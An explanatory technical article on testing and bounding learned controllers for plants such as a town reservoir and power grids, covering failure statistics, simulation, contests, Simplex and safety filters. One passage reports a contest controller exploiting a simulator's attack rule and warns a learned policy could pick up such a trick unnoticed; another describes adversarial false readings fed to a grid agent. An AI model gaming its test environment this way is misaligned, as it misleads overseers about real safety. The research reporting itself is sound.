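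Developers often estimate a model's uncertainty by training several copies from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ. Luo and colleagues added this difference to each prediction as a safety margin before comparing it with the plant's limits. The margin works if the predictions differ in unfamiliar conditions, but they may not, because all the copies learned from the same data. If every copy of the village's model relies on the time of day, they will all make the same prediction for an afternoon of pumping and be wrong by 10 centimetres. A drifting sensor can also cause errors in every copy at the same time.

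### How much a clean record rules out

A record of running without failure avoids several of these problems, because it concerns what the plant did and not what a model predicted. To work out what it proves, suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then

P(no failures) = e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

If this probability is 5% or less and no failure occurs, the town can rule out *r*, and every higher rate, with 95% confidence. Setting e<sup>−*rt*</sup> = 0.05 gives *t* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. To claim a given average time between failures, the town therefore needs the controller to run without failure for about three times that long.

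| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free running needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 12 failures a year | 3 months (2,190 hours) |
| Fewer than 1 failure a year | 3 years |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 342,000 years |

If one failure occurs, the required operating time rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, so a three-month trial with a single failure rules out only failure rates above 19 a year. The 95% confidence level means that a controller failing at the stated rate or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of a record this good, not that there is a 95% probability that the controller fails less often.

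Whether three months is enough depends on what the town counts as a failure. A limit of 12 a year may be quite acceptable for handovers to the fallback controller, and the trial supports that limit, but it is far too high for a reservoir having no water left for a fire. This is one reason to have a runtime monitor protect the fire reserve, because the town then needs much less evidence from the scheduler's own record. Even the old timer's twenty years without a failure rule out only rates above about one failure every seven years, although someone can read the timer's settings and see what it will do tomorrow.

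All these figures assume that the failure rate is constant, that the system stays the same, and that conditions during the trial represent those in later use. A trial from January to March contains no hot afternoons, so it breaks the last assumption if the scheduler is more likely to fail in hot weather. The town could count hot afternoons instead of hours, but to show that the scheduler fails on fewer than one in 100, it would need about 300 without a failure, which would take 30 years at ten a year. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) explains that a confidence level covers only the uncertainty within the data. Someone must argue separately, in words, that the data are valid and complete enough to support the claim.

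Learned controllers often violate the assumption that the system stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no single version had more than a day's record. A town could argue that the versions are similar enough to combine their records, but it would need evidence, such as results from running the same tests on every new version before it takes control.

### The 1993 arguments about testing

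Two 1993 papers on conventional software explain why engineers cannot show by testing that a system is extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, which may need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

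Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, using a statistical model to extrapolate how the failure rates of six experimental programs fall as developers find and remove bugs. In one program, the failure rate would reach the target after developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They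 argue that no better statistical method will solve this, because the record contains too little information.

They warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so the software has to run for a long time afterwards before anyone can trust it as much as before. Retraining a learned scheduler carries the same risk. They also warn that software's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Ten towns with the same scheduler could collect 34 years of running in less than three and a half, but the total would be little evidence for an eleventh town with different demand or pumps.

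A supervisory controller with a good fallback and a separate protection system does not need to be as reliable as a flight control system, so the 1993 arguments do not rule out using one. They do show that a short trial without failures cannot prove that the controller will almost never cause a serious failure. Even a long trial is far too short to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours.

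### Giving credit for other evidence

The 3/*r* rule assumes nothing is known about the controller before the trial. The town usually has some evidence from design reviews, earlier tests and experience with similar software. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trial results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. Researchers at City, University of London, later developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this requirement.

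The assessor makes only one statement: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The calculation then assumes the worst case that fits this statement. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is only just above *r*, the rate that the town wants to rule out. After *t* failure-free hours, the probability that the rate is no higher than *r* is at least

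θe<sup>−ε*t*</sup> / (θe<sup>−ε*t*</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

Suppose the town wants to claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, and an assessor is already 90% sure that the rate is below one in a million hours. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim then takes about nine and a half years without a failure, which is much less than 34 years but still too long to wait. A three-month trial raises confidence only from 90% to 90.2%, so nearly all of it comes from what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% takes 37 years, so the prior evidence doesn't shorten the wait.

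The method also needs ε to be well below *r*. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is below *r*, but cannot support a stricter bound, will still be 90% sure after any number of failure-free hours. In the worst case, the rate is either just below or just above *r*, and a failure-free record is almost equally likely either way.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* similarly criticises numerical confidence scores in general for depending on subjective judgements. A figure of 90% might be reasonable for a simple program that someone can read line by line and that resembles dozens of others with long records, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network that controls a plant in ways no one has tried. The calculation is still useful because the assessor has to state the number,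 which other people can then challenge.

### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli make one exception to their pessimism, for systems that make decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. They set it aside because flight controls make ten or more decisions a second, but the reservoir's scheduler makes only four an hour. The 300,000 hours (34 years) needed to claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours contain 1.2 million decisions. If a computer can test each one in a tenth of a second, testing them all would take about 33 hours.

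Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. For a pump command, that means calculating how the water level would change. The test therefore needs a simulated reservoir and 34 years of realistic demand, including the kind of hot Saturday that the town has rarely recorded.

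## Simulation and staged testing under representative conditions

A test programme for the reservoir's scheduler is representative if it covers the whole operating domain, including rare conditions and equipment failures, even if it does not resemble an average year. If the town tests the scheduler on 100 days picked at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is a very hot Saturday, because there are only one or two a year. The sample will almost certainly include no day on which the level sensor stuck while the radio link was down.

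Some requirements need test days in their natural proportions because they concern frequency, such as the requirement that the forecast be within 40 cubic metres an hour 99% of the time. To test for hazards, testers should instead choose conditions in which something could go wrong. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that tests based mainly on a model's accuracy, or on the variety of its inputs, give little evidence about the safety of the whole system. They want test scenarios to come from formal specifications. For the reservoir, that means working from the requirements table and the limits of the operating domain.

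### From replay to the live plant

The easiest test to run is a replay. The scheduler receives old records and proposes commands, which engineers compare with what the operators did. Replaying a year's 35,040 decisions takes about an hour at a tenth of a second each. A replay can reveal crashes caused by missing readings, forecasts that go wrong every August, or plans that exceed the limit on pump starts.

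Replaying historical records through a scheduler can't show how the plant would have responded to its decisions. Suppose the records show the level falling from 2.00 to 1.80 metres during an hour of peak demand with one pump running. The scheduler proposes running neither pump, which would have lowered the level to 1.40 metres by the end of the hour. But the next reading, 15 minutes later, is 1.95 metres because the operators had a pump on, so the scheduler makes its second decision from a level that its first would not have produced. Engineers therefore see four separate decisions but not their combined effect over the hour. The records do show the outcome where the scheduler's decisions match the operators', but its savings come from the decisions that differ.

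Simulation fills this gap by calculating the plant's response. This is easy for the reservoir, because engineers can feed in past demand, which hardly depends on which pumps are running, and work out the level from the formula. A chiller plant or a power grid needs a much more elaborate simulator. Mistakes made in simulation are also harmless, so a policy can learn there by trial and error, which it cannot do on a working grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) gives this as the reason researchers needed Grid2Op, an open-source simulated grid. A simulator can create conditions that have never occurred at the plant, such as a heatwave with one pump out of service, but it cannot show the effect of anything its builders left out.

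In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real control equipment to a simulated plant. The town's pump controller, fallback controller and radio link would sit on a bench while a computer generates the level signal and calculates the effect of each command. Testers can then unplug the link, freeze the reading at 2 metres, and time the fallback's takeover. They might discover that the fallback's ten-minute timer restarts whenever a stray message gets through. A software-only simulation would probably miss this, because its programmer would have simulated a timer that works as specified. Bench tests still can't reveal a worn pump or a sticking valve, and they run in real time, so each test of the full timer takes at least ten minutes.

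Mismatches like this also occur between two pieces of software. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 2026) entered a controller in a grid-control contest. It estimates how power will shift when a line opens, which depends on the grid's current layout. In their own tests the controller updated these estimates at every step, but on the contest's platform the same code kept using the layout from the start of each run.

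In shadow mode, the controller runs on live data, and the software records its commands without carrying them out. Live data include late readings, readings from newly replaced sensors, and demand from houses that did not exist last year. Three months of shadow mode give 8,760 forecasts for a period that the vendor could not have trained on, enough to check the 99% requirement for that season. The runtime monitor can also run in shadow mode to show the town how many commands it would have blocked, and operators can object to proposals that look wrong.

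Shadow mode, like replay, can't show how the scheduler's own decisions would affect the reservoir, because someone else is controlling it. A scheduler that would drain the reservoir in a few hours can look sensible for months if the operators keep topping it up. The village's model from the previous section, which based its forecasts on the time of day and not on the pump, would pass both replay and shadow mode with no forecast errors.

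A short period of limited live operation would expose it. The town could let the scheduler command the real pumps on weekday mornings, with the level between 2 and 3 metres and an operator watching. This is the only stage that shows how the real plant responds to the controller's own commands. But it covers very few conditions, since no town will let its reservoir run low with a broken sensor as a test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes the same trade-off between simulation, which is limited by the simulator's accuracy, and physical testing, which is limited by the choice of scenarios and the length of the test. Evidence about rare and faulty states will therefore come mostly from simulation and bench tests, even after the controller has gone live.

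When the model changes, it goes through the earlier stages again. The Dutch measurement institute VSL, which is developing tests for grid software with European partners, also considers verifying software once to be insufficient. For a controller that retrains every day, only replay and software simulation are fast enough to repeat after each retraining.

### The power-network competitions

Some of the best-documented simulation tests of supervisory controllers come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests begun by the French transmission operator RTE. Contestants submit software agents that operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power shifts onto other lines, which can start a cascade. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that in the first contest,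 held that year, agents could only switch connections, and the organisers assessed them on ten secret scenarios.

The 2020 contest was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results. Agents had more than 70,000 possible switching actions and could also adjust the output of power stations, at a cost. The final test consisted of 24 one-week runs, two from each month, and a run ended as soon as any customers lost power. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acted, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training.

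A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. A utility would learn more from the weeks in which the agents failed. In the track with the opponent, every agent failed in the same nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. In the other track, every agent failed in the same seven weeks, all of which had high shares of renewables. Some of these blackouts may have been impossible to prevent, in which case they don't count against the agents. Marot and colleagues thought that two of the nine weeks were nearly impossible with the available controls, and that three of the seven began with too many overloads to fix.

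The most impressive run by the winner, Baidu's agent, also ended in a blackout. On a simulated December morning, the opponent cut a major high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Over the next four hours the agent took 20 actions, some in combinations that Marot and colleagues called superhuman. That skill did not carry over to the next emergency, and the agent failed after a new attack. Marot and colleagues thought a human could most probably have handled that attack, but this is only a judgement, because they do not report having a human try and they list this week as one of two that were nearly impossible.

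Training against an opponent made a large difference to performance under attack. An agent from an earlier contest, which had trained without an opponent, scored 58.21 when tested without one and 19.10 with one. Baidu's agent, which had trained against the opponent, fell only from 71.21 to 61.05. The earlier agent's respectable score without an opponent gave almost no indication of how it would perform under attack.

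In the 2021 contest, agents also had to raise an alarm when they needed a human's attention. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the two best agents each completed 16 of 24 scenarios, and seven of the eight scenarios each agent failed were the same. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have had about three in common. A controller from another team may therefore be a poor backup, because it is likely to fail on the same difficult days.

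Scores have risen since. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report an agent that survives for an average of 98.43% of a four-week run on a small grid with 14 substations, compared with 10.5% for an agent that does nothing. This average doesn't show how many runs ended in a blackout. In the 2026 contest, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 189 of 208 unseen weeks on a grid with 186 lines, so it failed about one week in 11 under deliberately harsh conditions. It uses optimisation and simulation, with no learned decision rule, and the learned components the team tried brought no measurable benefit.

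The contests also simplify control by usually assigning the whole grid to one agent, whereas several controllers often share control of a real grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski et al., 2026) provides a benchmark for shared control.

### Feeding the controller false readings

The 2026 contest is named after AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's official summary. It had also built software that imitates equipment failures and cyberattacks.

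In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) used such software on a published learned agent that runs the 14-substation grid. They altered the readings the agent received but not the simulated grid itself. Each result is an average over 35 runs of up to four weeks.

They interfered in three ways. One program introduced random faults, which set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor for half an hour on average. Another changed the readings at every step by up to 10%, in whatever direction made the agent's best action look worse. They chose 10% because earlier research had found that the grid's usual data checks miss errors of that size. A third program learned by trial and error when and how to interfere. It could make similar small changes or replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number.

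In most tests with random faults or constant small changes, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal survival time and total reward. Against the program that had learned when to strike, both fell below 30% of normal. A controller can therefore pass many random tests and still have a serious weakness. These results are not an estimate of what would happen in service, because few attackers could practise for thousands of steps on a copy of the grid, and a simple check would catch a reading that suddenly drops to zero.

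The random faults also made the agent take more actions to earn the same reward, an effect that survival time does not measure. In the reservoir, a scheduler that reacts to every bad reading could keep the level within its limits but wear out the pumps.

### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the town's simulator assumes that each pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour, but the real pumps have worn and deliver 170. At peak demand with both pumps on, the simulated level rises 20 centimetres an hour and the real level rises 8. A policy trained in this simulator may learn to let the reservoir run low and refill it just in time. If the town then tests the policy in the same simulator, it will pass no matter how many days are simulated, because the simulator still overstates how much the pumps deliver.

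Keeping some scenarios out of training doesn't solve this, because they come from the same simulator. Zetto and colleagues tested their agent on such scenarios. Similarly, *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) presents a learned dispatcher developed and assessed in one simulator, Flatland. These results are good evidence for comparing methods but much weaker evidence about a particular railway or grid.

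In the 2020 power-network contest, all of the top ten agents in both tracks tried out possible actions in the simulator before choosing one. They could not foresee attacks or future demand, but the equations that predicted an action's effect were the same ones that determined it, whereas a real control room has only an imperfect model of its grid.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues exploited a more specific flaw. In the 2026 contest, the simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it might target there is already out of service. Their controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region. Over 764 test weeks it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 without this tactic. It completed 706 weeks with the tactic and 679 without it, so most of its success does not depend on it. But a storm can still hit a region where one line is already off, and the missing line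 leaves less spare capacity. The opponent's rule also penalized reconnecting lines, which is normally sensible. A controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152, because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again.

These researchers understood the rule and disclosed it. A reinforcement-learning policy could learn the same trick from its rewards without anyone noticing, so testers should investigate any behavior that has no obvious physical benefit.

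To validate a simulator, engineers first decide how accurate it has to be. The scheduler keeps a margin of 2 centimetres per 15-minute interval for forecast error, and a simulator that is wrong by 2 centimetres cannot test that margin. The town might require the simulator to be accurate to half a centimetre per interval, which corresponds to a flow error of 10 cubic metres an hour. Engineers then compare the simulator with plant records that they did not use to build it, separately for each season and pump setting. Because ordinary records contain few unusual commands, they should also run deliberate tests on the plant, such as starting a pump at an odd hour. If that pump is worn, the level after an hour will be 6 centimetres lower than the simulator predicts.

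Grid operators have learned that the choice of model matters. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) explains that operators typically set safe limits using a simplified planning model but check them in real time using a more detailed one. The investigation of a 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California showed that the two models can give conflicting results. The paper also describes a European incident in which a switch opened and split a substation in two. Lines overloaded, and within 20 seconds the grid had broken into two islands. Planners knew that such a switch could open, but the simplified model does not represent switches inside substations, so studies that use it do not reveal the danger.

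Cassiadoro and colleagues also note that realistic data on adverse conditions are scarce, since nearly all records come from normal operation. A simulator is therefore hardest to validate in the conditions where the town most needs it. One partial remedy is to test the controller on a range of plausible simulated plants, for example with pumps that deliver anywhere from 160 to 210 cubic metres an hour. Another is to have a different team build a second simulator. If the controller passes in one and fails in the other, someone has to find out which simulator is right.

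### Choosing the conditions

Even a perfect simulator needs a list of conditions to simulate. Suppose the town's engineers vary five conditions: the weather (frost, mild, warm or hot), the type of day (working day, Saturday, Sunday or holiday), the starting level (low, half or full), the level sensor (correct, stuck or offset) and the radio link (on or off). There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. A software simulator can run them all in minutes, but the hardware-in-the-loop bench would take more than nine months because each simulated day takes a real day.

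Testers often settle for covering every pair of levels, because many faults need only two conditions to coincide. This takes at least 16 tests here, since each of the 16 pairs of weather and day needs its own test. The 16 tests below cover every pair. Each cell gives the starting level, the sensor and the link.

| | Working day | Saturday | Sunday | Holiday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frost | Low, correct, on | Half, offset, off | Full, correct, on | Low, stuck, off |
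| Mild | Half, stuck, on | Low, correct, off | Low, offset, on | Full, correct, off |
| Warm | Full, offset, off | Low, correct, on | Low, stuck, off | Half, correct, on |
| Hot | Low, correct, off | Full, stuck, on | Half, correct, off | Low, offset, on |

The only hot Saturday in the table starts with a full reservoir. The dangerous case, a hot Saturday with a low reservoir, is missing because it needs three conditions to coincide. Covering every group of three conditions would take at least 48 tests, and these 16 cover at most 160 of the 314 groups. A sensible plan is to run all 288 combinations in simulation and these 16 on the bench, along with any others identified in the hazard analysis.

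Testing every combination still leaves a lot untested. The level falls for ten minutes if the link fails just after a command to stop both pumps, and rises if it fails just after a command to start them, but both cases count as "off" in the table. Each combination therefore needs many runs with different timings and patterns of demand.

Published studies vary widely in how many test conditions they cover. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) evaluates a grid controller on five unseen weeks for each grid, and the controller survived all five on the smallest grid. By the same reasoning as the 3/*r* rule, that result rules out only a failure rate above 45% of weeks. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) uses three sets of 100 unseen outages, which is much better. Its main results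 are the average and spread for each set, but a utility would also want to see the result for the worst outage.

### Searching for rare failures

In a stress search, a program looks for the conditions that bring the controller closest to failure. It tries a scenario, measures how low the reservoir gets, changes the scenario, and keeps the changes that lower the level further. Tjhay and colleagues' learned attacker did this for the grid. Engineers have to limit the search to plausible conditions, or it will return unrealistic failures, such as the town running out of water when everyone opens every tap.

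For the reservoir, a search might find that the design in the requirements table has no allowance for sensor error. The monitor hands over at 1.10 metres because the level can fall 10 centimetres during a ten-minute takeover. Suppose the sensor reads 5 centimetres too high, an error too small for the monitor to detect. If the link fails at peak demand while both pumps are off and the sensor reads 1.10 metres, the true level is 1.05 metres and will fall to 0.95 metres before the fallback starts the pumps. The town can fix this by raising the handover level to 1.15 metres. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it may not have covered the conditions that would cause a failure. A search also doesn't show how often a failure will occur.

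Importance sampling estimates that frequency. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then give each result a weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of condition *x*, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate over *N* tests is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the tests that failed.

Suppose the town has 10 very hot days a year, but very hot days make up half of 10,000 simulated days. The reservoir drops into its fire reserve on 20 of the simulated days, all of them hot. Each failure gets a weight of (10/365)/0.5, or about 0.055, so the 20 failures count as about 1.1. The estimate is one failure in about 9,100 days, or 25 years. With days in their natural proportions, the same 10,000 tests would produce about one failure, too few for a useful estimate. Producing 20 would take about 500 simulated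 years.

The method can give a wrong estimate if testers misjudge which conditions are dangerous. Each ordinary day in this example has a weight of 1.9, so a single failure on one of them would count for more than all 20 hot days together and reduce the estimate from 25 years to nine. The method also needs accurate figures for how often each condition occurs. If the climate warms until the town has 30 very hot days a year, the estimate falls from 25 years to about eight, even though neither the scheduler nor the simulator has changed.

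## Guarantees from limiting the controller's authority

Even 10,000 simulated days give the town only an estimate of how often the scheduler will let the reservoir run low, and that estimate no longer applies once the vendor retrains the model. The town can rely much less on such estimates if it limits what the scheduler can do. Suppose a few dozen lines of ordinary code switch the pumps from the scheduler to a fallback controller before the level becomes dangerous. The town then has to show that this code and the fallback controller work, which is far easier than showing that a neural network does.

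This is called bounded authority, which means that limits on what the controller can command are enforced outside the learned model. Zheng and colleagues describe it as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose any command but can act only while an independent check allows it. The town still wants an accurate model, since a poor one will waste electricity and constantly trigger the check.

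### Limits on value and rate

The simplest bound is a fixed range. Suppose a learned controller chooses the chilled-water temperature for a data centre, and code in the chiller's own controller keeps this setpoint between 6 and 12 °C and lets it move by at most 0.5 °C every 15 minutes. If the current setpoint is *s* and the learned controller proposes *p*, the chiller receives

min(max(*p*, 6, *s* − 0.5), 12, *s* + 0.5).

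Anyone can check that the result stays in range for every number *p*. The code also needs a rule for a missing or meaningless proposal, such as keeping the old setpoint. If a faulty controller proposes 12 °C when the setpoint is 6 °C, the setpoint takes three hours to get there, which gives the staff time to notice. The same rate limit would make a return to 6 °C during a heatwave take three hours, so it is better to slow only the changes that increase risk. Limits in the local controls are among Google's eight safety mechanisms for data-centre cooling.

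Fixed limits on the scheduler's commands do little to protect the reservoir. The scheduler can only command zero, one or two pumps, and each of these is the right command at some time of day. Stopping both pumps is sensible when the water level is 3 metres but dangerous when it is 1.05 metres, so the town needs a limit that depends on the level.

### Switching to a fallback controller

In 2001 Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, says it describes an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. In this architecture, called Simplex, the complex, high-performance controller runs the plant while a monitor watches. The monitor hands over to a simple, trusted controller when the plant gets close to a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. *The Use of the Simplex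 Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the idea to deep learning, points out that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast program safely. A small piece of code that has been proved correct lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead.

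A pump command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell at the time whether it is the best one. In Sha's design, the monitor rejects any command that might take the plant outside the region where the simple controller can recover, and accepts all others, whether or not they are the best. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

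Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: a fault in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run in time, and it must work despite the faults that the design is meant to tolerate. The reservoir's fallback has its own computer and level sensor at the pumping station, which helps with the first property. The second depends on how early the monitor switches to the fallback.

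### Deriving the switching levels

Suppose the monitor reads the level only when a new command is due, every 15 minutes. In the worst case it finds the level just high enough, the scheduler stops both pumps, and 15 minutes later the monitor finds the level too low. The fallback may then need 10 minutes to take over. At peak demand with both pumps off, the level falls 0.6 metres an hour, so it falls 0.25 metres in those 25 minutes. The sensor may also read 0.05 metres too high. To protect the 1.0-metre limit, the monitor must therefore switch at

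1.0 + 0.6 × 25/60 + 0.05 = 1.30 metres.

The worst case for overflow is both pumps running with no demand. The level then rises 0.8 metres an hour, or 0.33 metres in 25 minutes, and the sensor may read 0.05 metres too low:

3.8 − 0.8 × 25/60 − 0.05 ≈ 3.41 metres.

The values of 1.10 and 3.66 metres in the requirements table were based on a perfect sensor and a monitor that watches the level continuously. A monitor that checked once a minute could wait until the level reached 1.16 metres.

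The proof for the lower limit has two steps. First, if the last acceptable reading was at least 1.30 metres, the true level was at least 1.25 metres, and it will be at least 1.0 metres when the fallback takes control, whatever the scheduler has done in the meantime. Second, the fallback runs both pumps, which raises the level even at peak demand. Neither step assumes anything about the learned model, so the proof still holds if the vendor retrains the model or the town buys a different one.

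The proof assumes that demand never exceeds 300 cubic metres an hour, that each pump delivers 200, that the sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres, and that the takeover lasts no more than 10 minutes. The town can check these with meter records, flow tests, a measuring staff and a stopwatch. If the town had instead chosen 1.30 metres because no simulated run had drained the reservoir from that level, it would have useful evidence but no proof. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish between thresholds based on testing and limits derived from formal analysis.

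### One failed pump

Suppose one of the two pumps has broken down. The monitor hands over on time and the fallback commands both pumps to run, but the working pump delivers only 200 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 300, so the level keeps falling by 0.2 metres an hour. Even if the fallback takes over immediately with 1.30 metres in the reservoir, the town starts using its fire reserve after an hour and a half. If the handover has already used up the margin, the town starts using the reserve at once. All the software has worked as designed, but the proof doesn't apply because one of its assumptions is false.

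*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) analyses this weakness. When control switches to the fallback, the plant must be inside the fallback's invariant set, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. A physical failure changes the plant and can shrink that set. The set includes every level between the reservoir's limits when both pumps work, but it is empty when only one pump works and peak demand never ends.

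Peaks in demand are temporary. If they last at most three hours and demand then drops below 200 cubic metres an hour, the monitor could protect the reserve with one pump by switching at 1.82 metres. This allows 0.25 metres for the first 25 minutes with no pump, 0.52 metres for the rest of the peak with one pump, and 0.05 metres for sensor error. Using that level all year would prevent the scheduler from using a large part of the reservoir. Raising the level only after a pump fails would restrict the scheduler less, but it doesn't help if the reservoir is already below 1.82 metres by then. A standby pump may be better.

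Wang and colleagues add a second monitor to detect such changes. It predicts how the plant should behave and measures the discrepancy. With both pumps supposedly on at peak demand, the reservoir should rise 5 centimetres in 15 minutes. If it falls 5 centimetres instead, the fallback should take over, even if the level is still high. However, their proof assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it could cover a new leak but not a failed pump.

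Smaller errors in the plant model are easier to allow for. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that treats errors in demand and in the model as disturbances of limited size and plans how the pumps will respond to them. On a model of the network in Randers, a Danish town, this method kept the network within its limits better than two standard forms of predictive control, at a comparable cost. The guarantee covers only errors up to the assumed size, which came from simulations and demand data.

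### Shields and predictive safety filters

Simplex takes all control away from the scheduler, even if only its last command was unsafe. A shield replaces the unsafe command and leaves the scheduler in control. For the reservoir, the shield can apply the same 25-minute calculation to each command.

| Command | Lowest reading at which the shield allows it | Highest reading at which the shield allows it |
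| --- | --- | --- |
| No pumps | 1.30 m | Any |
| One pump | 1.14 m | 3.58 m |
| Both pumps | Any | 3.41 m |

If the scheduler proposes no pumps at 1.20 metres, the shield runs one, whereas Simplex would already have switched to the fallback.

Nobody can write such a table for a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures and flows. A predictive safety filter works out the answer while the plant is running. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for a whole plan *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub> whose first command is as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal:

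minimise ‖proposal − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖, subject to *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *u*<sub>*i*</sub>), with every state *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and command *u*<sub>*i*</sub> within its limits, and *x*<sub>*N*</sub> in a known safe set.

Here *f* is a model of the plant, and the safe set consists of states in which a trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits. If such a plan can start with the proposal, the filter passes the proposal unchanged. If the filter finds no plan of full length, it follows the rest of the last plan it found. When that plan ends, the plant is in the safe set and the trusted controller takes over.

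The guarantee depends on how the filter treats uncertainty. Suppose its safe set is levels of 1.30 metres and above, and the scheduler again proposes running no pumps when the level is 1.20 metres. The model predicts a fall to 1.05 metres in 15 minutes, after which both pumps could bring the level back to 1.30 metres in another 75 minutes. A filter that makes no allowance for error will accept the proposal. But if the sensor reads 5 centimetres high and the link fails, the true level will reach 0.90 metres before the fallback responds. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version therefore tightens the limits along the plan as uncertainty grows, and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. They tested it on a simulated pendulum.

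In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail, because the plant may end up in a state from which no acceptable plan exists. They add a second calculation with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the filter works. A filter also needs information about the plant's state, but a water network may have pressure gauges at only a few junctions. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) develops a version for plants whose state is not measured directly.

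A rule-based override can look like a shield and guarantee very little. In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues trained a policy to run the pumps of D-Town, a simulated network with seven tanks, then added a rule-based program that could override it. Over 168 simulated hours, the override raised the share of readings within the safe range from 76% to 85%, and the normalised cost rose by about 30%, from 0.168 to 0.218. One tank's share of safe readings fell from 98% to 83% because it was on the same group of pumps as another tank, and the rules were based only on that other tank. The rules were sensible, but nobody had shown that following them would keep every tank within its limits.

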